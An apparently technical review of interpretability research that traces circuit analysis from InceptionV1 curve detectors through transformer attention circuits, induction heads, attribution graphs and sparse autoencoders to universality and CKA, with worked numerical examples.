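Feature visualization and dataset examples suggest what a neuron responds to. Circuit analysis tries to explain how the network computes that response from earlier features. Researchers developed circuit analysis on InceptionV1, and adapting it to language models took much more rework than adapting feature visualization to vision transformers.

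### Reading a curve detector from its weights

Olah and colleagues started from the claims that features are the basic units of a neural network and that weights join them into circuits people can understand. They also conjectured that similar circuits form in different networks. Someone who knows what the neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 detect can try to use the weights connecting them to a neuron in the next layer to work out what that neuron detects.

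The main example is a family of ten curve detectors in one early layer, each tuned to curves at a different orientation. These neurons get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. Because the connection is a convolution, a 5 by 5 grid of weights joins each earlier neuron to each later one, with one weight per relative position. When an earlier and a later curve detector are tuned to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace a curve, and the weights around them are slightly negative or near zero. The later neuron therefore responds when the earlier one detects short pieces of curve all along a longer curve. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation each later detector is tuned to.

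This interpretation is slightly simplified, because Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights of two successive layers into one grid, which ignores the ReLU between them. They also didn't understand the role of many smaller weights.

They offered seven arguments that the neurons really detect curves. Four concern the neurons' responses to optimised images, photographs, drawn curves and rotated photographs. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran these tests in detail in *Curve Detectors*, mostly on a single neuron. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. Weak activations were far more common and harder to classify. When the team weighted images by how strongly they activated the neuron, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total, though some of the other images contained faint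 curves that Cammarata had missed. Drawn curves raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above average, but barely visible changes to a drawing could shift it by several standard deviations.

The other three arguments concern the circuit. The weights implement a plausible method of detecting curves, later neurons use the detectors to recognize shapes such as circles and spirals, and weights written by hand to follow the same method give similar results. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by the same group, supports the last argument with a small network built from scratch. Its artificial curve detectors approximated the responses of the real ones over a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence because a serious misreading of the weights would probably have produced a network that didn't work.

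Cammarata and colleagues also used the weights to explain responses to single photographs. An earlier neuron's contribution to a later one is its activation times the weight connecting them. This is exact, because the later neuron adds up these contributions before applying ReLU.

The team expected to understand the ten neurons in a week but spent months on them. Polysemantic neurons were a bigger obstacle, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later reported that sparse autoencoders separated some of these neurons into cleaner features and revealed curve detectors that the neuron-by-neuron search had missed.

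### Splitting an attention head into two parts

All layers of a transformer share the residual stream, so any layer can pass information to any later one, and no simple grid of weights connects one feature to the next. Elhage and colleagues recovered the connections between layers by multiplying the matrix one layer uses to write to the stream by the matrix a later layer uses to read from it. They call the products virtual weights. Rotating the stream's axes leaves the products unchanged, which is useful because those axes have no privileged meaning.

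Attention was less familiar. A convolution always combines the same relative positions, whereas an attention head uses the text to compute how much information to take from each position. Elhage and colleagues show that convolution is a special case of attention in which each head attends to one fixed relative position. A 5 by 5 convolution corresponds to 25 such heads.

To analyse heads whose attention does vary, they regrouped the matrices. Let x_i be the residual stream at the current token and x_j the stream at that token or an earlier one. A head has query, key, value and output matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Leaving out a scaling factor, it gives position j the score

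(W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights A_ij that sum to one, and the head then adds the following to the stream at position i:

Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

An attention head's four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, affect its output only through two products. The query-key circuit, W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where the head attends, and the output-value circuit, W_O W_V, determines what it copies from there. Queries and keys are less informative separately, because rotating both in the same way would not change any attention score.

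In a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, multiplying these products by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key table gives the attention score between any two tokens. The output-value table shows how much attending to a token changes the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues mostly looked at the largest entries. They found that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copied, raising the logits of the tokens they attended to.

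The tables also explain some odd mistakes. A head that helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the current word, "in" or "at", affects only how much the head attends to "keep", and attending to "keep" promotes both "mind" and "bay". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in the weights.

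### Why neurons in language models resisted

If researchers fix the attention weights at their values from one run, an attention-only transformer becomes a linear function of its input tokens. They can then multiply out the layers into a sum of paths and study each path's matrix separately. One path runs directly from the embedding to the logits, others pass through one head, and others pass through several heads in turn.

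An MLP prevents this because its neurons apply a nonlinear function to their inputs. Researchers would have to understand the neurons one by one, as they had in InceptionV1. They had reason to expect this to work, because MLP neurons have a privileged basis and there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions, which should reduce the need to pack several features into one neuron. But Elhage and colleagues found most neurons hard to interpret, and they suspected superposition was the cause. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to short phrases with similar meanings.

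"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" left MLPs out of the models it studied. This was a considerable limitation, because MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and many attention heads in a full model interact with them.

### Induction heads

With two attention layers, one head can use the output of another. The most important example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If the text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, the head promotes [B]. After "Mrs Dursley", for instance, a second "Mrs" makes "Dursley" more likely. The circuit works as follows:

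1. At the position of B, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and writes information about A into the residual stream.
2. At the second A, a head in the second layer forms a query from A. The key at B's position now contains the information that A came just before, so the query matches it and the head attends to B.
3. The second head's output-value circuit copies B, which raises its logit.

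The second-layer head is the induction head. It needs the first head because otherwise the score for B would depend only on B and the current token, not on what came before B. The method works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occur together in ordinary text.

Elhage and colleagues checked this account against the weights. If it is right, the combined query-key matrix should match tokens with themselves, and the output-value matrix should copy them. Both properties tend to give a matrix positive eigenvalues, which means it maps certain inputs to positive multiples of themselves. Both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues in every induction head. They later found a bug in the code that measured how heads feed into one another. The corrected results still show the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to several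 recent tokens.

Multiplying out the weights is much harder in larger models with MLPs, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. The paper studies 34 transformers and examines whether these heads account for in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. It measures in-context learning by how much lower the model's error is at the 500th token than at the 50th.

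In-context learning appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The measure of it rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. The timing alone is weak evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning, because nearly all the models trained on the same text in the same order, and something else could have changed at that point.

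Olsson and colleagues ran a better test by changing the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which makes the first head in the circuit unnecessary. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. Both results were what the explanation of the circuit implied, even though it had not been derived from this architecture.

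The team also ran more than 50,000 ablations of heads. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, the ablations showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggested that they are the main cause. The team did not ablate heads in the largest models. In one with 13 billion parameters, some heads that copied random sequences also helped translate between English, French and German, but a few examples can't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

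### From reading weights to patching

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used interventions to find a circuit in GPT-2 small, a complete language model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads. The circuit performs indirect object identification, the same name-identification task that Venkatesh later tested, in which the model should complete "John gave a mango to" with "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the model's accuracy on this task as roughly 80%.

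Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces only the signal that one component sends to another. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. For example, name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, and S-inhibition heads suppress "John", the subject. The circuit passed tests of whether it reproduces the model's behaviour, includes everything relevant and leaves out everything unnecessary, but the tests also revealed gaps.

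The meaning of "circuit" had changed. For Olah and colleagues, a circuit consisted of features and the weights between them. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) defines it as the smallest part of a model that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task, made up of whole attention heads and MLPs. Patching can establish that a head matters for a task without anyone examining its weight matrices. But the result applies only to the prompts tested, and the head may do other things on other prompts.

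Some of these heads do seem to have general functions. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the circuit for this task in the larger GPT-2 Medium with the circuit for answering questions about the colours of listed objects, and found that about 78% of the heads were the same. An intervention based on the shared circuit raised accuracy on the colour questions from 49.6% to 93.7%. This improvement is better evidence than the overlap because it required a fairly accurate idea of what went wrong, whereas damaging almost any important component makes a model worse.

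### Attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which again use features as the unit of analysis and also include MLPs in the circuit. They replaced the MLPs with transcoders and froze attention and normalisation at their values for one prompt, so each feature affects later ones linearly.

The contribution of one feature to another is the first feature's activation times a virtual weight. To get this weight, one follows the vector that the first feature writes to the residual stream through the frozen attention heads, then takes its dot product with the vector that the second feature reads. Suppose a feature at an earlier token writes (1, 2). A head attends to that token with weight 0.5, and its output-value matrix swaps the two numbers, so (1, 0.5) arrives at the current token. If the second feature reads along (3, −2), the virtual weight is 1 × 3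 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2. If the first feature's activation is 4, it contributes 8 to the second.

Cammarata and colleagues used the same calculation for curve detectors. Unlike the weights in InceptionV1, which are the same for every image, a virtual weight here includes attention weights that change with the prompt.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) applied the method to the Qwen-3 language models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an". In its graph, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an", so the model represents the noun before it produces the article. When the correct article was "an", setting such planning features to zero made it less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many failures. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change to the planning features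 had much effect when the correct article was "a", the more common answer.

Hanna and Ameisen then held the other features fixed, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, which is consistent with the graph, where much of the influence passes through the features that promote an article.

An attribution graph that freezes attention leaves out the query-key half of every head. In the sequence [A][B]...[A], it can show that the prediction of B came from the earlier B, but not the central step of induction, which is that the head attended there because the two As matched. Hanna and Ameisen state that the effects they compute are exact only for fixed attention patterns and normalisation.

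The method therefore relies on the transformer's position-by-position MLPs, additive stream and separate attention weights. Mamba has no attention weights, so it must perform induction without them. Diffusion models pose another problem because they run the same weights at every step. Multiplying an activation by a weight and changing a feature to test its effect do not require any of these architectural properties.

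### Back to images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4B, which answers questions about images. A vision encoder turns each image into 256 vectors, and a 34-layer language transformer processes these vectors together with the text. Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the transformer's 34 MLPs on text, captioned photographs and questions about images.

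Much of the method carried over, but the researchers had to change the tracing code because image tokens in this model can attend to later image tokens as well as earlier ones. Interpreting the features was harder. Image tokens can't be read like words, so the researchers mapped the regions the vision encoder attended to, but these maps sometimes missed the relevant part of the image. Computing feature activations for one graph of about 1,000 features took 20 GPU-hours, and people still had to group the features into a circuit by hand.

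For a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet", the graph runs from general planet features to features that combine the planet's appearance with its name. When Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those they had found for Earth, the output changed to Earth. Features that combine visual and verbal meaning generally appeared only from about layer 20, although some number features responded to images earlier. The planet features also activated features for space shuttles, which were not in the picture.

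Another graph concerned a six-fingered hand, which the model describes as having five fingers. A visual feature for hands fed into features for the number five, and the researchers found no feature for six. They suspect that the encoder didn't pass on clear information about the extra finger, but the language model may instead have failed to use it.

The graphs can't settle this, because Yang and colleagues put transcoders only in the language model. They didn't trace the encoder, which does the processing most similar to InceptionV1's, building objects from edges and curves. They also studied only one model, judged the results of their interventions qualitatively, and ran those interventions on a version of the model modified to include the transcoders. The Mars experiment is therefore good evidence about the modified model but weaker evidence about the original.

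### What survived the move

| | InceptionV1 (2020) | Attention-only transformers (2021) | GPT-2 small (2022) | Attribution graphs (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | Neuron | The two circuits of an attention head | Whole attention head | Transcoder feature |
| Connection | Trained weight | Product of weight matrices | Effect of patching | Activation times virtual weight |
| Applies to | Any image | Any text | One type of prompt | One prompt |
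| Important test | Rebuilding the circuit by hand | Repeated random tokens | Path patching | Changing feature activations |

Researchers studying transformers kept the idea of features joined by weights, although they set it aside for a time when they worked on whole attention heads. They also still expected an explanation to predict the result of an intervention. They changed the unit of analysis several times and needed new mathematics for attention, which has no counterpart in InceptionV1.

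An attribution graph is less general than the weights behind a curve detector, which are the same for every photograph. The graph describes one prompt, and a different prompt may produce a different graph. Supporting a claim about how a language model generally performs a task therefore requires many graphs, or interventions across many prompts like those of Hanna and Ameisen.

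## Sparse autoencoders across language, vision and biology models

Unlike a transcoder, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only activation vectors, which can come from an attention layer, a convolution or a recurrent state. Researchers have therefore trained SAEs on language models, image classifiers, protein models, a genome model and, more recently, Mamba.

### How an SAE separates overlapping features

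Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe an SAE with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations:

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

The decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

x̂ = b_d + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1, W_e is a matrix of learned weights, and b_d and b_e are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

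‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The two terms are the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, as in sparse coding. Fixing the length of each direction prevents training from shrinking the penalty simply by making every f_i tiny and every d_i long.

Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. Taking the dot product with (1, 0) doesn't isolate feature 1, because feature 2 alone at strength 3 produces the activation (1.8, 2.4), which gives 1.8 for feature 1 when it should give 0. An encoder with the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and no offsets, separates the features and correctly gives 0 for feature 1 and 3 for feature 2.

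| Features present | Activation | Encoder output | Σ f_i, feature directions | Σ f_i, neurons as directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 at strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Feature 2 at strength 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | (0, 3) | 3 | 4.2 |
| Both | (3.8, 2.4) | (2, 3) | 5 | 6.2 |

A dictionary that used the two neurons as its directions would also reconstruct every activation perfectly. Training moves toward the feature directions only because they make the penalty smaller.

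A third feature can also fit along (−1, 0), with the encoder row (−1, 0). At strength 4 it gives the activation (−4, 0), and the encoder returns (0, 0, 4) because ReLU turns the negative value for feature 1 into zero. If features 1 and 3 occur together at equal strength, they cancel out and no encoder can recover them, but sparsity makes this rare.

The objective can also favor a dictionary entry that is not a real feature. If features 1 and 2 often occur together in the proportions above, an extra entry pointing along (3.8, 2.4) would represent the pair with a total activation of about 4.5 instead of 5, which lowers the penalty. The penalty also shrinks activations. With λ = 0.2, the best activation for a lone feature of strength 3 is 2.9, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error it introduces. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed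 number of the largest activations.

### From a one-layer transformer to production models

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so searching neuron by neuron would have missed the feature.

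They also tested how features affect the model's output. Removing the feature made Arabic-script tokens less likely, and text generated with features fixed at high values matched their interpretations. These results are stronger evidence for the interpretations than the examples that activate the feature, because an SAE is trained only on the activations, not on what later parts of the network do with them. Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the improvement that the MLP makes to the model's predictions.

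*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* took much the same approach at about the same time. By 2024, researchers had scaled SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, according to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Back to InceptionV1 and on to vision transformers

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton applied SAEs to the convolutional network where circuit analysis began. The network produces an activation vector at every position in the image. Gorton sampled ten positions per image, favouring those with large activations, because most positions show things like plain backgrounds and produce small activations.

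The known curve-detecting neurons did not cover every orientation. Gorton tested the SAE features on drawn curves and found some that responded to the missing orientations. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover feature that still responded to both orientations. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the leftover feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the leftover feature was a failure of the SAE and not something the network represents.

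The drawn curves make this more convincing than a set of plausible labels, because earlier work had established how a curve detector should respond to them. But Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents selected examples. The paper shows what activates the features but doesn't test how removing them affects the network's output.

The architecture still affected the choice of which vectors to collect. Some of InceptionV1's layers have parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton at first trained SAEs on single branches, expecting each feature to stay within one. Later SAEs trained on whole layers showed that many features are spread across branches, which an SAE trained on one branch can't reveal. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there.

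Vision transformers offer a similar choice between one vector for the whole image and one for each patch. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained SAEs on the patch vectors of three vision models (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) using three sets of photographs. To score a feature, they had a model caption each part of an image. A language model then used captions from five images that strongly activated the feature to guess what it detects, and predicted the feature's activations on ten other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

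| Type of SAE | Share of features active at once | Variance explained | Interpretability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard (ReLU with a penalty) | 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

Good reconstruction therefore didn't make the features easy to interpret. But the results for the standard SAEs are hard to generalise from, because a dictionary with half its features active is barely sparse. The captions also discard visual detail, so a low score may reflect a poor description of the image rather than a poor feature. In a survey, the automatic scores correlated with human scores at 0.62, but with only 14 images the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

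The scores also don't show that SAEs work worse on images than on text. Chiaburu and colleagues cite a score of about 0.15 for an SAE on a language model, although the cited study used different explainer models. The usual measures of SAE quality also mostly failed to correlate with one another. One of them, the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are, didn't agree with the caption-based score either. A researcher's conclusion about whether SAEs work on a new vision model could therefore depend on the measure used.

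### Genomes and proteins

Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, mixes convolution with attention, so it differs from both InceptionV1 and a standard transformer. *PairSAE* (2026) lists Evo 2 and the protein language model ESM2 among the models in which SAEs have found interpretable features. *PairSAE* extends the method to models that predict how proteins fold together.

Biology has a large body of independent annotation, which language lacks. In a study described by Chiaburu and colleagues, Gujral and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on ESM2 and compared the features with Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. They found strong associations between particular features and the functions recorded in UniProt, a protein database. Language-model descriptions of the features also predicted their activations well, with scores of about 0.66 for whole proteins and 0.63 for single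 amino acids.

Comparing SAE features with protein annotations resembles the check that Olshausen and Field could make against recordings from simple cells. The agreement is good evidence that the features track real properties of proteins, but those properties are also reflected in patterns in the amino-acid sequence, which is the model's input. An SAE could pick up these patterns even if ESM2 made no use of them. Training an SAE on an untrained copy of ESM2 and comparing its features with the same annotations would show how much of the agreement depends on what the model learned.

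### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap and colleagues ran that kind of control on language models. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and in some versions they replaced the trained weights with random ones of the same average size and spread. The gap in interpretability scores between trained and random models was visible in the smallest model and narrowed in larger ones. Scores fell to near chance only when they gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so that the same word no longer produced the same input.

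One possible explanation applies to many architectures. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves z as sparse as before. A random linear layer therefore preserves any sparse structure already in the text. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random nonlinear layers can make activations sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

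The features themselves differed between random and trained models. In random models they tended to respond to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers", which made them easy to describe and so they scored well. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broad features still had accurate descriptions. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model: many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and they couldn't find sensible interpretations for the rest. Researchers can therefore supplement the usual scores by counting how many different tokens activate each feature, which takes little extra work but measures abstractness only indirectly.

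### Disagreement between random starts

SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, which suggests that they don't simply uncover a network's true features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired up the features of SAEs that differed only in their random initialization, and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 30% for an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and 42% for one with about 33,000 on Pythia-160M.

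Comparing more runs helped only a little. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had accurate descriptions, including one for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, so a single run can miss interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

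Two later papers are more optimistic. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a consistency score of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on language-model activations and argue that researchers should prioritize consistency. The score is an average correlation between matched features, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the features were shared.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for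 their lower frequency.

The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of activation space in every run. Two SAEs can represent the same plane with different pairs of directions, in which case the plane is a real finding but the individual directions are partly arbitrary.

The 75% and 30% figures are compatible, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller model and a dictionary of 16,384 features, and Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. The reply is fairly convincing for GPT-2, where the features that matter most are largely stable. It is less convincing for large dictionaries on large models. Researchers would need to repeat the measurement on each new architecture before treating a single feature as a unit of the network.

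### Comparisons with simpler methods

An SAE should also do better than one that has learned very little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs with versions partly fixed at random values. In one version, the feature directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The probing test uses one feature to predict a labelled property of a text, such as its sentiment. The editing test's aim is to change one fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing others.

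| SAE on Gemma-2-2B | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starts | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matches the trained SAE on every measure, and the best probing and editing scores come from different versions, so the paper's claim that the restricted versions match trained SAEs is a little too strong. Across two models and several settings, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

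"Near random" is also less restrictive than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along something it learned. But the editing score was still 0.68 with a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a component of only about 0.31. A high editing score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

Another alternative is to use the network's own MLP neurons instead of an SAE. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the same kind of probing. On Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was 0.846 for SAE features, 0.827 for the model's own neurons and 0.798 for a randomly initialised transformer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.879, 0.876 and 0.837. SAE features thus did only slightly better than the model's own neurons on this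 test, and even the random transformer scored within 0.05 of the SAE.

Researchers who already know which property they are looking for can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the property directly from the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that in one study the apparent advantage of SAE-based probes shrank when ordinary probes had an equally good way of combining information across tokens.

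The gap was larger for steering. Researchers can make Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language by adding the difference between its average activations on different languages. On a benchmark that scores both the language and the relevance of the answer, steering with this difference scored 84.5, while steering with the equivalent built from SAE features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

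Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests miss what SAEs are mainly for. A probe requires labelled examples of a property someone has already thought of, whereas an SAE can suggest properties nobody was looking for. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that SAEs can be useful for such exploration. SAEs may therefore be useful even when probes outperform them, but a feature found by exploring still needs its own test. Both Heap and colleagues and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* present their results as criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs fail.

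### A stronger test for a new architecture

The fact that a sparse autoencoder runs on a new architecture is weak evidence that the autoencoder explains the network. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers could use a feature's description to predict the effect of changing that feature, with suitable controls.

When editing features, replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction also introduces the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding to the original activation only each feature's change multiplied by its direction. In the two-neuron example, removing feature 2 from (3.8, 2.4) means subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (2, 0). In a real activation, any part that the SAE failed to capture would stay unchanged.

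Even a successful edit can change the output through a route that the network never normally uses. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first tracks a concept but has no effect on the output, while the second affects the output but is always 0 in normal use. The activation is (2, 0) when the concept is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. If a researcher patches only the component along the direction (1, 1) from a run with the concept into a run without it, the activation becomes (1, 1), and the output changes because the second number is no longer 0. Researchers can guard against this by keeping edited activations within their natural range and checking that later layers respond as they do in ordinary runs.

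A genome model would suit such a test. Suppose an SAE feature seems to mark protein-coding DNA. Adding it partway through a non-coding stretch should lower the probability the model assigns to stop codons, the three-letter signals that end a protein, at positions where they would cut the protein short. The effect should be larger than that of an equally strong edit along a random direction or along a feature from an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the model. It should also reappear with SAEs trained from other random initializations.

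## Whether different networks learn the same features and circuits

Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar data learn the same features and circuits. If it is true, much of what researchers learn about one network will apply to the next. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, the networks' solutions belong to the same family, but which of them a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

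Adding hours on a 12-hour clock illustrates the difference between weak and strong universality. One network might represent each hour as a turn of 30 degrees, so 5 becomes 150 degrees and 9 becomes 270. Their sum, 420, is equivalent to 60 degrees, the angle for 2. Another network might turn 150 degrees per hour. After removing full turns, 5 becomes 30 degrees and 9 becomes 270, and their sum, 300, is this network's angle for 2. Both networks add angles, but the angles are different features, which would fit weak universality but not strong.

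### From matching neurons to a general claim

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) ran an early test in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four networks based on AlexNet from different random starts, and each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly. They then matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most with its own. The correlations between matched units ranged from around 0.3 to near 1, so only some features had a close counterpart in the other network.

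Two networks can both have a feature even when their individual units match poorly. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that uses six units to represent faces and another that uses five. Pairing the units one to one leaves one of the six without a partner, even if both networks represent the same information about faces. They found that networks often shared groups of directions but divided them differently among individual units.

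Olah and colleagues made universality a general claim about features and circuits, and supported it with two kinds of low-level feature: curve detectors, and units that help find the edges of objects by responding to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other. They had seen both in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, all convolutional. They called this evidence anecdotal and didn't know whether such features were typical.

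They wrote that if the strongest form of universality were true, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of visual features and look for its entries in every new model. If universality were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that the designs stopped changing every year.

### Two measures of similarity

Li and colleagues' measure, maximum pairwise correlation, compares single neurons, while centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers. The two measures can disagree, as a small example with four images shows. Networks A and B have two neurons each, and network C has one. The numbers are activations after subtracting each neuron's average.

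| Image | Network A | Network B | Network C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Dog | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| Car | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| Bus | (0, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 |

To correlate A's first neuron with B's first neuron, we multiply their activations image by image, add up the products and divide by the product of the two lists' vector lengths. This gives 2/(√2 × 2), or about 0.71. No other pair of neurons from A and B has a higher correlation. In C, A's first neuron has a perfect match, but A's second neuron has a correlation of 0.

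CKA comes from representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists use to compare brain areas, individuals and species without pairing up their neurons. For each system, they tabulate how similar its responses to each pair of stimuli are, then compare the tables. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), using dot products to measure similarity. In network A, cat's dot product is 1 with itself, −1 with dog and 0 with car. In network B, these values are 2, −2 and 0, and every other entry is also double A's.

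CKA is the cosine of the angle between two such tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, so A and B score 1. It can also be computed directly from the activations:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y have one row per input and one column per neuron, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 16/(√8 × √32) = 1 for A and B, and 4/(√8 × 2) ≈ 0.71 for A and C.

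Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two sets of network activations are, ignoring differences in rotation and overall scale. This makes it useful for comparing architectures, whose layers may have different widths and no matching neurons. Kornblith and colleagues tested it on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random initialization, matching each layer of one network to the most similar layer of another. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best of several measures based on canonical correlation, an older technique. They also used CKA to find sensible correspondences between the layers of networks with and without residual connections.

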